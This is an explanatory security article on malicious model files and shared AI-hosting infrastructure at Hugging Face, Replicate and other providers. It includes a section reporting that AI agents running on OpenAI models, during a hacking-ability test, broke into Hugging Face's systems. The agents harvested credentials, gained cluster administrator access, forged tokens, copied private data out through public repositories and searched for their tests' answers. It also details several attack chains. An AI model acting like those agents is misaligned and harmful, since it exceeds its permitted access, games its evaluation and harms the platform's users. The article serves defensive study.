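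Users with private models faced a further risk. To convert a private repository, a user pastes a personal token into the web form, and the same process that opens strangers' files handles the token. HiddenLayer warned that an attacker who hijacked the converter could steal the token and view every private model and dataset the user had access to. The form asks for a token with read access, which is enough to open a pull request. Stealing such a token would expose private files but would not let the attacker overwrite them directly.

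### How far a forged proposal could have spread

An attacker with the bot's token could propose changes to other people's models, but an owner still had to accept them. HiddenLayer argued that most owners would, since the proposal came from an official account and looked like a security improvement. The bot's pull request to one of Google's image-recognition models had been accepted, while another that only changed the README had been rejected. That model had 3,836,972 downloads in the previous month.

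HiddenLayer gave three broader figures:

- The bot had made 42,657 contributions to repositories on the Hub.
- Google and Microsoft, which had both accepted some of its proposals, hosted 905 models between them.
- HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from each company. Those that had accepted a proposal had 16,342,855 downloads in the previous month.

These numbers measure how widely people trusted the bot, not how many models anyone tampered with. The 905 includes models that the bot never touched. HiddenLayer reported no actual theft and found no sign of compromise in the Google model. But its press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024), describes anyone who had entered a token for a private repository as "liable to have had their token stolen", which is more than the demonstration supports.

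A forged proposal could have contained a working safetensors file with different weights, giving the model, for example, a hidden weakness that lets a particular person past a facial recognition system. A faithful conversion leaves the numbers unchanged, so an owner can check for changes by loading both files, using the restricted reader for the old one, and comparing the tensors with a short program. The press release calls such changes "exceptionally challenging and time-consuming" to identify. That seems too pessimistic for a conversion, where the likelier problem is that few owners would think to check.

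Some users might have loaded a forged file before the model's owner decided whether to accept it. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated*, a change to the Transformers library, connected the library to the converter Space. If a user required safetensors and the repository had none, the library looked for an open pull request containing a converted copy. If it found none, it requested one from the Space and waited. It then loaded the weights from the pull request, whether or not the owner had accepted it. In the standard text of the bot's pull requests, such as SFconvertbot's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, Hugging Face described the new file as equivalent to the old one but free of code, and told owners that the demonstration widgets on their model's page would use the new file even if they never merged it.

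### What Hugging Face changed

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give it time to add safeguards or shut the service down. Hugging Face kept the service and, by June 2024, had switched the converter to the `weights_only` reader, as the auditors had recommended the year before. This stops the attack that HiddenLayer demonstrated and barely limits the converter, which only needs to read the tensors.

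In April 2024, Hugging Face made a related change to text-generation-inference, its program for serving language models. Narsil's *Pickle conversion now requires `--trust-remote-code`* (2024) rightly treats pickles like Python code from a stranger's repository. One of its commits describes the change as a "soft deprecation", so operators of older setups may have received a warning rather than a refusal.

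The downloadable version of the conversion script was slower to improve. Some time after August 2024, Checkmarx's *Free Hugs* showed that it still ran code from a crafted model. A command-line option skips the script's confirmation prompt, and Checkmarx noted that an attacker could hide this option in a model's README instructions. Checkmarx advised readers never to rely on a conversion tool to make a suspicious model safe.

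In a 2024 post about its work with the security company Wiz, Hugging Face explained why it still accepted pickles. It had considered banning them or doing nothing, and chose what it called a middle ground of scanning, warnings and promoting safetensors. Hugging Face also said it had "significantly" segmented the areas where its systems use models.

The conversion Space was still running in March 2026, and Hugging Face staff had updated its script about two months earlier. The script still used the restricted reader, but the same process still opened the untrusted file, held the bot's token and received the tokens that users typed in. An attacker would now need a flaw in the restricted reader, or in something else the process parses, and would gain much the same access as in 2024. The Space's package list had not changed for almost three years. If it pins an old version of PyTorch, the Space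 would miss any later fixes to the restricted reader.

Little isolation is documented. HiddenLayer describes the Space as a container on a platform where any user can run code, and concludes that the risk fell mostly on the Hub's repositories and users rather than on Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's guide to the converter covers the download, conversion and pull request, but not how the company separates jobs, which outside addresses the container may contact, or what the bot's token permits. The claim about segmentation is too general to answer these questions, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker who entered through dataset processing and then collected cloud credentials.

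Intruders may also have seen some secrets stored with Spaces after gaining access to the platform in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. Hugging Face revoked the tokens among those secrets and recommended fine-grained tokens, which have limited permissions. These help ordinary users more than they help SFconvertbot, because the bot needs access to every public repository.

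### Converters that other users run

Anyone can publish a conversion Space, and many people have. They vary in what they accept and in what they ask users to hand over:

| Space | What it reads | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| *Universal Model Weight Converter* | PyTorch, safetensors, NumPy and HDF5 files | To upload only files they trust |
| *SDXL Model Converter* | Image-model checkpoints, including from any web address | A token with write access, to upload the result to the Hub |
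| *Export transformers model to ONNX with HF Optimum exporters* | PyTorch models on the Hub | A token with read access, to open a pull request |

The write token is the most worrying of these. If an attacker used a malicious checkpoint to take over that Space and keep control of it, they could collect later users' tokens and overwrite those users' models without any proposal or review. Advising people to upload only trusted files doesn't protect the other users of a shared Space, because an attacker will ignore the advice.

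Copies of Hugging Face's converter are a problem too, because fixes to the original don't reach them. In March 2025, at least one community copy loaded pickles without explicitly enabling the restricted reader, and it still labelled its proposals as coming from Hugging Face's Space. According to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the restricted reader became the default in version 2.6, so a copy running an older version would still run a malicious file's code.

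Other Spaces convert models to GGUF and usually quantise them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. Typically, a Python script reads the original weights and writes a GGUF file, then llama.cpp's quantiser, written in C++, parses that file and writes a smaller one. The script carries the usual pickle risk if it accepts pickles, and the quantiser exposes the Space to memory corruption. An attacker has less control over a GGUF file written by the script than over one uploaded directly, but still supplies the model's tensor shapes and metadata. The platform provides a container for each of these Spaces, but the Space's author decides which credentials to put inside it.

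### Separating the reader from the identity

Hugging Face's converter had an account and internet access because the same program opened the pickle file and delivered the converted one. Code in a stranger's model could therefore use that account, which Google and Microsoft trusted. Conversion itself requires no account, and no internet access once the converter has the file.

Splitting the work between two processes would put much less at risk. The first would open the pickle in a fresh container with no token and no network, write a safetensors file and shut down. The second would hold the bot's token and users' private tokens, and would never open the pickle. It would check the safetensors file, which has a far simpler format, and open the pull request.

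HiddenLayer used its own repository, so requiring people to own the repositories they submit would not have stopped it. But that rule would have made an unrequested proposal from the bot look odd to the repository's owner.

Under the two-process design, a malicious pickle could still make the first process write the wrong weights, and the second would publish them. But with a new container for each job, this would affect only the model that contained the pickle, and whoever put the pickle there could already change that model's weights.

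## The breach of Hugging Face's dataset workers, July 2026

In July 2026, intruders broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems by uploading datasets (collections of examples for training or testing models) that the company's automated workers opened. The case is also relevant to model files because these workers, like those that scan and convert models, parsed strangers' uploads while holding credentials. One of the two ways in also relied on the same feature of HDF5, the format of older Keras models, that let a crafted Keras model read files from a server's disk.

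The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI models, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability at the time. They took the credentials they found and used them to extend their access, whereas HiddenLayer had left the conversion bot's token untouched.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary at length. OpenAI later published its own technical report, which gives more detail on what the agents did at each stage.

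### How the workers open a dataset

Hugging Face Hub hosts datasets as well as models. Its dataset service converts datasets and lets programs request the first rows of a dataset without downloading all of it. For either job, a worker has to open the uploaded files and turn their contents into rows.

Both ways into the workers went through their dataset loader, which follows a configuration that comes with the dataset and specifies, among other things, which files to read. An uploader therefore controls both the data and some of the instructions for reading it.

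The workers ran on Kubernetes, which runs containers in groups called pods. Each pod runs on a machine called a node, and a set of nodes managed together is a cluster. An intruder who runs code in one pod should not be able to control its node, let alone the cluster.

Publishing a dataset requires only a Hub account. The agents didn't open their own, because one of them had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset.

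### Secrets returned as rows of data

The first method of entry used HDF5's external raw storage, which lets a file store an array's bytes in other files. The HDF5 library opens those files when a program reads the array.

On 11 July, according to OpenAI, an agent published a dataset whose HDF5 file listed paths on a worker's disk. When the worker opened the file, the library read the files at those paths with the worker's permissions, and the service returned their bytes to the agent as the dataset's first rows.

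This works because a program can read any file as an array of small numbers, and nothing about a password's bytes distinguishes them from a series of measurements. The word "key", for instance, becomes 107, 101, 121, which anyone can turn back into letters.

One of the files was a special Linux file from which a process can read its own environment variables, the settings it received when it started. Operators often pass passwords and tokens to containers in these variables, and this worker's included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agent also obtained the worker's source code, which would have helped it look for other weaknesses in the loader.

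The agent got all this without running code on the worker or corrupting its memory, so several of the defences in the earlier cases would not have stopped it. The file contained no pickle for a scanner to detect and called no functions for PyTorch's restricted reader to block. A library written in Rust would still have read the same files. Cutting the worker off from the internet would not have helped either, because the secrets left through the service's normal output. The leak depended on the loader following external references and on the worker having access to secrets, so changing either would have stopped it.

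Hugging Face's first statement described both ways in as "code-execution paths" and called one of them "a remote-code dataset loader". Eleven days later, the timeline described that route as a file read. An operator who relied on the first statement might have turned off remote code and assumed the service was safe, when it would still have been open to this attack.

Elastic, which sells security software, reports that the agent first tried to make Hugging Face's loader fetch data from the cloud's metadata service. This failed because the loader accepted only web addresses on an approved list. The agent then switched to local files. The list covered only one of the ways a dataset can refer to outside data.

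### A template run as code

The file read let the agents read secrets but not control the worker. They gained control by template injection, again through the dataset's configuration.

The weakness involved fsspec, a Python library that gives programs a common way to open files on a local disk or in cloud storage. It can build a virtual set of files from a descriptor, which lists where the real data is and may contain Jinja templates. The worker filled in these templates outside Jinja's sandbox, so an expression in an untrusted descriptor could run an operating-system command.

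An agent first confirmed, without running a command, that the method would work. Later on 11 July, an agent used it to run a command on a production worker. OpenAI identifies this as the first time its agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

A descriptor that lists file locations carries the same risk as a GGUF chat template, though it looks even less like a program than a pickle does. A service that does not need such templates can refuse them.

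### From one pod to several clusters

The agents repeated the attack on other workers and eventually ran code on 41 of them. They controlled the workers through a public dataset on the Hub. A script on each worker checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to it. Blocking connections to unfamiliar websites would not have stopped this traffic, because the workers also contacted the Hub as part of their normal work.

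The script also collected temporary credentials for the worker's node from the metadata service, much as Wiz's researchers had done on Hugging Face's inference cluster in 2024. The list of approved web addresses had stopped the loader from reaching that service, but it didn't restrict other programs on the worker. Blocking the service's address at the network level would have stopped both the loader and other programs from reaching it.

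The node credentials had limited permissions. When one agent tried to use them to explore the wider cluster and read its secrets, Kubernetes denied the requests. Other agents used different routes to obtain root access (full control) on at least one production node. They also used a worker's service account, the identity Kubernetes gives a pod, to read a secret belonging to the company's tool for managing cluster access. This secret let them list about 54 destinations and view one cluster's contents with an administrator's read access.

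Early on 12 July, agents created a pod in a separate cluster with access to its host machine's files. OpenAI says less than 13 hours passed between the first code execution in a single pod and administrator-level access across several clusters.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), several cloud providers, its source code and its staff messaging platform. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed the code in one private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered the automated build, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found no tampering.

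Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agents' actions, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the incident. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
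| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through Kubernetes and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, keeping access and cleaning up |

The total includes actions on an outside machine that the agents used as a base, so it overstates how much they did inside Hugging Face. By OpenAI's dates, about 4,900 of the actions came before the first file read. The actions also include many failures and repetitions. Elastic notes that the agents sometimes retried things that had already worked.

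### What the intruders took from customers

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed the contents of five customer datasets. The names and files of all five suggested that they were related to the tests the agents were taking, and the agents were apparently trying to find the answers. The only other customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or Spaces.

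The breach affected only five datasets, a small number for a site of this size, probably more because of what the agents wanted than because Hugging Face had separated its customers well. On 12 July, an agent used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge an access token, then downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. An intruder who can forge tokens doesn't need to break into each customer's account separately. An intruder looking for valuable private models, rather than test answers, might have taken much more.

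This was cross-tenant access, and it began when a worker opened a file to show a few rows. The agents also moved some of the private data out by copying it into public repositories on the Hub. In one case they encrypted a 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset.

### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face closed both routes through the loader. It removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected nodes, and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. As a precaution, it began replacing other secrets, and it advised users to replace their own tokens.

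The company tightened its clusters' rules on which pods they accept, because the agents had created pods with access to the host machine. It also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had gone from their first file read to control of a node on a Saturday.

The repairs listed in the 16 July disclosure do not include removing credentials from the process that opens uploads. Closing the two routes prevents those attacks, but another flaw in the loader could expose any secrets the worker still holds. The two-process design would suit these workers as well as the conversion Space.

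### Was it a vulnerability in HDF5?

The file read started an argument about who was at fault. A presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, called it "a vulnerability in HDF5 dataset parsing" and "the HDF5 vulnerability". The HDF Group, which maintains the format, rejects both descriptions in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*.

The HDF Group points out that external storage is a documented feature that has existed since HDF5 1.0.0, released in November 1998. The agents' files were valid, and the library read the external files listed in them, as designed. The library can read only what the program using it can read. Hugging Face's service let an uploader use its permissions by opening the file and returning the result. The HDF Group therefore calls the service a confused deputy.

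It also argues that blaming the format may lead defenders to look for the wrong fix. Installing a newer version of the HDF5 library would not have protected the service.

Hugging Face's repair of the flaw supports this. Heber (2026), writing as The HDF Group's executive director, explains that Hugging Face changed how its own dataset software handles external references, without needing an update to HDF5. The same file would also have been nearly harmless on a worker with no secrets to read, even with the same version of HDF5.

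Google had already treated a similar flaw this way in February 2026, when it registered the Keras file-reading flaw as a fault in Keras rather than in HDF5. GCVE's *Arbitrary File Read in Keras via HDF5 External Datasets* (2026) classifies the flaw as letting an outsider control a file name or path. Forkast, a news site, likewise places the July vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's data-loading pipeline.

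The word "parsing" is also a poor fit if it means that the HDF5 library misread the file. But the phrase in the presentation could also mean that Hugging Face parsed HDF5 datasets in a flawed way, which is close to what The HDF Group argues. The shorter label, "the HDF5 vulnerability", is harder to defend.

HDF5's default behaviour is still open to criticism, because a developer who asks the library for an array may not realise that the request can open other files on the machine. To prevent this, every program that handles strangers' files has to include its own check, and its developers have to know that they need one. The Keras developers missed this need, and so did Hugging Face, even though the Keras flaw had been on public record for five months. In that record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack.

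Developers who know about the problem can still miss part of it. The first Keras fix, for example, missed virtual datasets. OSV's *Arbitrary HDF5 File Read via Virtual Dataset Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026), published ten days before the file read at Hugging Face, explains that Keras did not check the property that marks a dataset as virtual.

Documenting a feature doesn't settle whether it should be on by default. Pickle's ability to call functions is documented too, with a prominent warning, yet PyTorch eventually made its restricted reader the default. HDF5 could also use a restricted reader by default for untrusted files, whether or not the original design was a bug.

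The HDF Group accepts part of this. Heber writes that "working as designed" does not resolve the issue, because HDF5 now runs in public services, where different assumptions apply than in the laboratories it was made for. It seems fairest to blame both Hugging Face's vulnerable service and the HDF5 default that made the mistake easy.

The HDF Group states that the incident involved "no HDF5 memory-safety error", which is true of the file read but may not be true of the whole incident. OpenAI's report describes another HDF5 technique, which an agent used on the same day to make a production worker read past the end of a block of memory and return a small amount of the data beyond it. This was a memory-safety error, but it is unclear whether the faulty code was in the HDF5 library or in other software that handled the data. Either way, the argument about external storage doesn't cover everything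 the agents did with HDF5.

### How the audit divided responsibility

*HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) examines the safety and security of HDF5 and the software around it. Heber and Pourmal drafted the report before the breach and published it on 31 August. Heber's position gives him an interest in how the report assigns blame, though it also lists weaknesses in the HDF5 library itself.

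Only one of the audit's 14 formal findings has the top rating, Critical. It concerns a dataset service that follows external storage paths chosen by an attacker and returns local files. Heber and Pourmal assign it to the operators of such services, who should act within 24 hours of discovering the problem. They treat Hugging Face's own service as repaired, based on what the company has reported.

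They rate the same feature lower, at High, when it appears in Keras model loading, where the attacker still needs a way to get the files back.

The most serious finding for the HDF5 library, provisionally rated High, is that a malformed file can reach memory-unsafe code in versions with known flaws. Heber and Pourmal trace this to a repeated failure to check sizes, counts and positions read from the file, the same kind of mistake that caused the overflows in llama.cpp.

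They also found places where the library may check such values only in assertions, which are tests that programmers include to catch mistakes during development. The version that users install may leave these tests out, so a file that stops a developer's copy could get past the same point in a released copy. Heber and Pourmal have not established which releases this affects, so they give it no rating and recommend cataloguing the cases within 30 days.

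### The proposed safeguards

The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* recommends that services reject external storage unless they need it. For most dataset services, this would affect few legitimate uploads, because a path on the uploader's computer would seldom work on the server. The main exception is a reference to another file in the same upload, which a service could allow separately.

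It also suggests identifying external references without following them. A file viewer could then warn that an array's data is stored elsewhere and show the path. A hub's scanner could do the same for model files, where an external reference is at least as suspicious.

Another recommendation is to limit which files the process can read. This would protect the worker's source code and most other files on its disk. It is less dependable for environment variables, because Linux normally lets a process read its own, and an operator thinking only of ordinary files could easily overlook them. The HDF Group's separate advice to keep credentials away from file-processing workers is safer, because it protects the secrets even if another parser flaw gives an attacker control of the process.

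The same rules should apply to HDF5's other ways of reaching outside a file, including virtual datasets and external links, which refer to objects in another HDF5 file. HDF5 can also load plugins, which are extra code for tasks such as reading an unusual kind of compression. The audit includes a flaw in TensorFlow 2.17.0, which looked for these plugins in a location it did not control, so someone with limited access to the machine could gain more access.

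In the longer term, The HDF Group wants to build these controls into the library. It proposes an "untrusted-file profile", settings under which HDF5 would reveal any attempt to use an outside resource and could refuse it by default. The HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file* describes separate profiles for trusted files, untrusted files and forensic work. The work is part of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation.

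The HDF Group hasn't settled the details and has asked developers which outside resources their programs need and which ones the profile should block. Some scientific workflows depend on external storage, so turning it off for everyone could make existing data unreadable. But if developers have to choose the profile themselves, it won't protect services whose developers have never heard of external storage, and those developers are the most likely to repeat Hugging Face's mistake. A compromise would be to keep old programs working and require new ones to state whether they trust the file.

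At the time of the audit, Heber and Pourmal had no evidence that anyone had adopted any of the proposed measures or that the measures worked.

### A similar flaw without HDF5

A service can make the same mistake with a format that has no external storage. On 24 July 2026, a public record described a file-reading flaw in `datasets`, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and sharing datasets. OSV's *Datasets Path Traversal via Unsanitized file_name Metadata* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-66007.

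The flaw affects datasets that consist of a folder of files, such as images, and a table describing them. Each row of the table gives a file's name, which the library joined to the folder's path without checking the name first. A name can refer to parent folders, so a crafted one could point outside the dataset's folder to any file the process had permission to read.

When someone then saved the dataset or uploaded it to the Hub with the library's functions, the library copied that file's contents into the result. A researcher who downloaded a crafted dataset, made a small correction and published a new version could publish a private file along with it, as could a conversion service that saves its results the same way.

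As with the 4-megabyte bug in llama.cpp, the flaw's severity rating assumes that a user takes part, so it understates the danger to an automated service. The record does not connect the flaw with the July breach, and the agents had other ways to read the workers' files.

The flaw also shows how a rule that limits a program to approved folders can fail, because a path can begin with an approved folder and still lead somewhere else. The program has to work out the file's final location, following any links on the disk, before checking whether it is in an approved folder. OSV lists versions of the library up to and including 5.0.0 as affected, and a later code change as the fix.

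## Hugging Face and Replicate: running customers' models on shared machines

An inference provider has a harder job than a service that shows a few rows of a dataset, because after reading a file it has to build the model and keep it running while people send it inputs. Providers often put several customers' models on the same machines, since graphics processors (GPUs) are expensive and few customers can keep one busy all day.

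In April and May 2024, the cloud-security company Wiz published studies of two such services, Hugging Face's and Replicate's. Its researchers uploaded malicious models, as any customer could have done, and then looked for ways to reach other customers' data. By the time Wiz published, both companies had fixed the flaws it found.

### From a private model to the node's identity

Hugging Face's Inference API let people try a model from its page on the Hub without installing anything. A user typed an input, and Hugging Face loaded the model on its own machines and returned the output. This worked for private models too.

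Wiz began with a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because its repository already contained the configuration that Hugging Face needed to run it. The researchers altered the model's pickle so that loading it would give them a remote command line, then uploaded the result as a private model. When they sent the model an input, Hugging Face loaded the pickle, and the researchers could run commands on its machine.

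According to Wiz, Hugging Face would run a user's pickle model even after the Hub's own scan had marked the file as dangerous. Other users couldn't flag a private model because they couldn't see it.

The researchers then refined the attack with code that replaced some functions in the Hugging Face program that handled the model's results. The model still answered ordinary questions, so a provider that tested it with a few of them would have found nothing wrong. When an input contained a secret keyword, the model ran a command and returned the output as its answer. Blocking outside connections would not have cut off the researchers' access, because they sent commands as inputs and received the results as answers.

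The code was running in a pod in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. Wiz's researchers, who had studied such clusters before, sent a request from the pod to the metadata service, which returned the node's credentials. The service identifies a caller by the machine the request comes from, so it treated a customer's code in a pod as the node itself.

Those credentials worked with Amazon, but the researchers wanted an identity that Kubernetes would accept. Amazon lets a node exchange its credentials for such an identity, because every node has to sign in to its cluster. The exchange requires the cluster's name, which the researchers tried and failed to guess. They then noticed that the node's credentials also let them list virtual machines, and a label on those machines contained the name.

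Kubernetes now treated Wiz's researchers as a node, so they could list every pod in the cluster and read the secrets that belonged to their own pod. A node needs this access to start pods and pass each one its secrets, but a customer's model doesn't. Wiz concluded that the secrets would have let an attacker move further through the cluster and possibly reach other customers' models.

The settings that allowed this were ordinary. Wiz describes the open metadata service as a common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's Kubernetes service, and the permission to list machines was also a default. Wiz had used the same technique as a puzzle in a public hacking game before it looked at Hugging Face.

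It is less clear how far the researchers themselves went. Wiz's blog post gives their steps only as far as the secrets, and mostly describes what an attacker could have done next. In a shorter incident record, Wiz reports that they gained access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. Wiz adds prompts to that list in the abstract of a later talk about several providers. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) quotes the researcher Hillai Ben-Sasson as saying "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts" at Hugging Face, Replicate and a third provider, SAP. "Accessed" may mean only that the researchers could have opened that many items. On either reading, Hugging Face's separation between customers had failed.

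### Keeping pods away from the metadata service

Wiz recommended that Hugging Face require the newer version of Amazon's metadata service and set a hop limit on it.

In the newer version, a program must first request a temporary token and then include it in every later request. The operator can limit how many network hops the reply containing the token may travel. Each device that forwards a packet lowers its remaining hops by one and drops the packet when none are left. A program running directly on the node receives the reply without any forwarding, but a pod usually has its own network inside the node, so the node has to forward the reply to it. With a limit of one, the node drops the reply instead of forwarding it, and the pod never receives the token.

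This fix takes little effort, but it has gaps. The operator also has to turn off the older version, which requires no token. The limit doesn't block a pod that uses the node's own network, because the reply then needs no extra hop. A network rule that blocks every customer's pod from reaching the metadata address is a useful second measure.

Wiz says it used "container escape techniques", but none of the steps in its post broke out of the container. Even a microVM would not have helped if the code inside it could send the same request to the metadata service.

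Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" and said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It also adopted Wiz's products for finding vulnerabilities and checking cloud settings, and built tools on them to fix some problems automatically, most notably in Spaces. Wiz was therefore writing about a customer, and both companies had reason to present the episode as a successful partnership.

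Hugging Face didn't say whether it had set the hop limit. If it had, the protection did not cover its dataset workers two years later, in July 2026, when the intruders collected node credentials from the metadata service there.

### The shared registry behind Spaces

Wiz found a separate weakness in Spaces, where users supply both the instructions for building a container and the application that runs in it. The researchers first ran commands in the finished container, which was well isolated. They then put commands in the build instructions, which Hugging Face ran in a different environment.

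The build machine stored finished containers in an internal registry that served many customers. Hugging Face had not limited access to it properly, so the researchers could download or overwrite any container image in it. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with a tampered copy. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face had isolated the running application with some care, but the build also ran untrusted commands and needed the same isolation.

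### Replicate's shared queue

Replicate sells access to models through an API and lets customers upload their own. Customers package a model with Cog, Replicate's open-source tool, which puts the model, the libraries it needs and a small web server into one container. Replicate's *Deploy a custom model* defines a model as a "trained, packaged, and published software program". Replicate runs whatever program the customer has packaged, so an attacker doesn't need a malicious pickle.

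Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that the researchers uploaded their own container to Replicate and had full control inside it. The container ran in a pod in a Kubernetes cluster on Google's cloud. This pod was much more restricted than the one at Hugging Face. It had no special privileges on the node, so the researchers couldn't easily escape from it. It also had no service account, so they couldn't communicate with the system that manages the cluster.

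They looked at the network instead. Linux can isolate a container's processes and its network separately. In Kubernetes, containers in the same pod normally share a network even when they can't see each other's processes. The researchers saw an open connection that belonged to a process missing from their process list, so another container had to be using the same network.

That connection went to Redis, an in-memory database that Replicate used as a queue for customers' requests and responses. The traffic was unencrypted and the researchers' container had permission to capture network traffic, so the researchers could read everything that passed between the neighbouring container and the queue. Their container also had permission to send packets it had built itself.

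They tried opening a new connection to send their own commands to Redis, but Redis required a password that they couldn't find in the pod. The neighbour's connection was already authenticated. Redis normally checks a password once per connection, not with every command, so anyone who could add data to that connection wouldn't need the password.

TCP, the underlying protocol, makes this possible. It numbers the bytes in a connection so that the receiver can put them in order. A program that can watch the connection can read the next number from the traffic, and if it can also send its own packets, it can insert data there. The server can't detect that the data came from another sender. The researchers inserted a harmless request for status information, and Redis responded. After investigating further, they concluded that the queue served many customers.

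For the final demonstration, the researchers targeted a request from a second account of their own. Each item in the queue contained the user's input, identifiers for the model, some information about the user, and a webhook, which is a web address where Replicate sends updates about the request. The queue's format didn't allow items to be edited in place, so the researchers inserted a short script that took the item out, replaced the webhook with the address of their own server, and put the item back. Their server received the input and then the model's output, and they showed that it could also change the output.

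With this access, an attacker could have read customers' prompts, queried their private models and altered the answers they received. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024 and found no harm to customers' data. According to nickstenning's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post on Replicate's blog, the company fully mitigated the flaw within 24 hours. Replicate encrypted all its internal traffic, removed certain network privileges from customers' containers, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

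Either change would probably have been enough to stop this attack, and making both guards against a mistake in one of them. Proper encryption would have prevented the researchers from reading the traffic or adding anything that Redis would accept. They also needed the network privileges to capture the traffic and build their own packets.

Neither change gave customers separate queues. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe another attack that reached a central Redis queue at Replicate. They escaped the container through a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU software and found the queue's password on the node. A password that gave access to only one customer's requests would have limited the damage from both attacks, but it would have made the queue more complicated to run.

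### Where the fault lay

News reports tended to blame the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* says Hugging Face's two flaws were in the models that users uploaded. The Hacker News' *Replicate AI Service* (2024) traces Replicate's problem to model formats that allow code to run.

That explanation is partly right for Hugging Face, because refusing pickles would have stopped the attack on the Inference API at its first step. But Hugging Face chose to load pickles knowing they could run code, so it needed a strong boundary around the loader. The explanation doesn't work for Replicate. Allowing only safetensors weights would have changed nothing, because customers also supplied the program that read them.

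In both services, the researchers got past the first boundary by using the operator's own access. On Hugging Face, the pod could fetch the node's credentials. Replicate's pod had no useful credentials, but it shared a network with a container that was already logged in to the queue. An operator can check for both problems without a malicious model by starting an ordinary customer's container and testing what it can reach.

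### What providers accept today

Some providers now accept only weights and run them with their own code. Together AI requires an uploaded model to be a fine-tuned version of a design it already supports, so customers can change the weights but not the architecture. It returns an error for unsupported base models and layer types. Its example of a valid upload contains safetensors files, and it requires that format for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model. DigitalOcean also limits imports to safetensors, according to its *How to Import Your Own Models (BYOM)*.

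These rules probably have more to do with compatibility and speed than with security, but they also help with security. A provider that already has the code for an architecture doesn't need to run Python files from the customer's repository, but it still has to parse the customer's configuration and weights. IBM's *Planning to deploy a custom foundation model*, for example, requires a configuration file for a supported architecture and warns that deployment may fail if the safetensors header contains metadata in an unsupported format.

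Fireworks AI's *Custom Models* guide also limits customers to listed architectures, but it is more permissive about weights, which can be safetensors or `.bin` files. PyTorch pickles usually have the `.bin` extension. The guide doesn't state whether Fireworks AI opens these files with PyTorch's restricted reader.

Fireworks AI also lets customers supply their own chat template, and the guide doesn't mention a restricted environment for filling it in. If a customer publishes a model, anyone with a Fireworks AI account can deploy it, so a crafted file could run in someone else's deployment. The choice of file reader therefore matters even for customers with dedicated machines.

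Fireworks AI does some of the parsing before a model is deployed. Customers who upload through the API have to request validation. Fireworks AI then checks that the files are intact and parses the configuration to find the model's architecture, precision and context length (how much text it can handle at once). When a customer deploys a model that handles images, Fireworks AI also automatically runs a sample image through it.

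Other providers accept customers' code. Hugging Face's paid Inference Endpoints service lets customers deploy any repository from the Hub and write their own program for handling requests if the standard one doesn't support the model, according to the *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation*. The service runs on dedicated infrastructure, unlike the shared Inference API that Wiz broke into.

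Cloudflare, a much larger company that runs a global network for websites and applications, is adopting Replicate's approach. Cloudflare (2026) announced in April that the Replicate team had joined the company and that it was moving Replicate's hosted models onto its own infrastructure. Cloudflare already ran custom models for large business customers on dedicated instances, and it planned to let anyone package a model with Cog and run it on its Workers AI service.

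Cloudflare's sample code for this loads a PyTorch file with the ordinary loading function and uses the result directly as a model. PyTorch's restricted reader would normally reject such a file, so a customer who copied the sample would have to turn the restriction off or use an older version of PyTorch. Doing so adds little risk for Cloudflare, because the customer can already run any code in the container. A customer who downloads the weights from a stranger is at risk, because the pickle would run with access to whatever secrets and inputs the customer gives that container.

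### What they publish about isolation

Providers publish less about how they separate customers from each other than about file formats. Baseten, which also hosts customers' models, gives the most detail of the five providers below.

| Provider | What its public pages describe |
|---|---|
| Baseten's *Secure model inference* | No GPU sharing between users, a separate Kubernetes namespace for each customer, network isolation, and minimal privileges for workloads and nodes |
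| Fireworks AI | "Logically isolated environments" for dedicated workloads and private network isolation, with no mechanism named |
| Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance*, for Inference Endpoints | Encryption, controls on who can call an endpoint, and malware and pickle scans, but nothing on how it separates customers' models |
| Replicate | One security page in its documentation index in March 2026, about API tokens, and none on separating customers |
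| Cloudflare | Nothing on isolation in its announcement about running customers' models |

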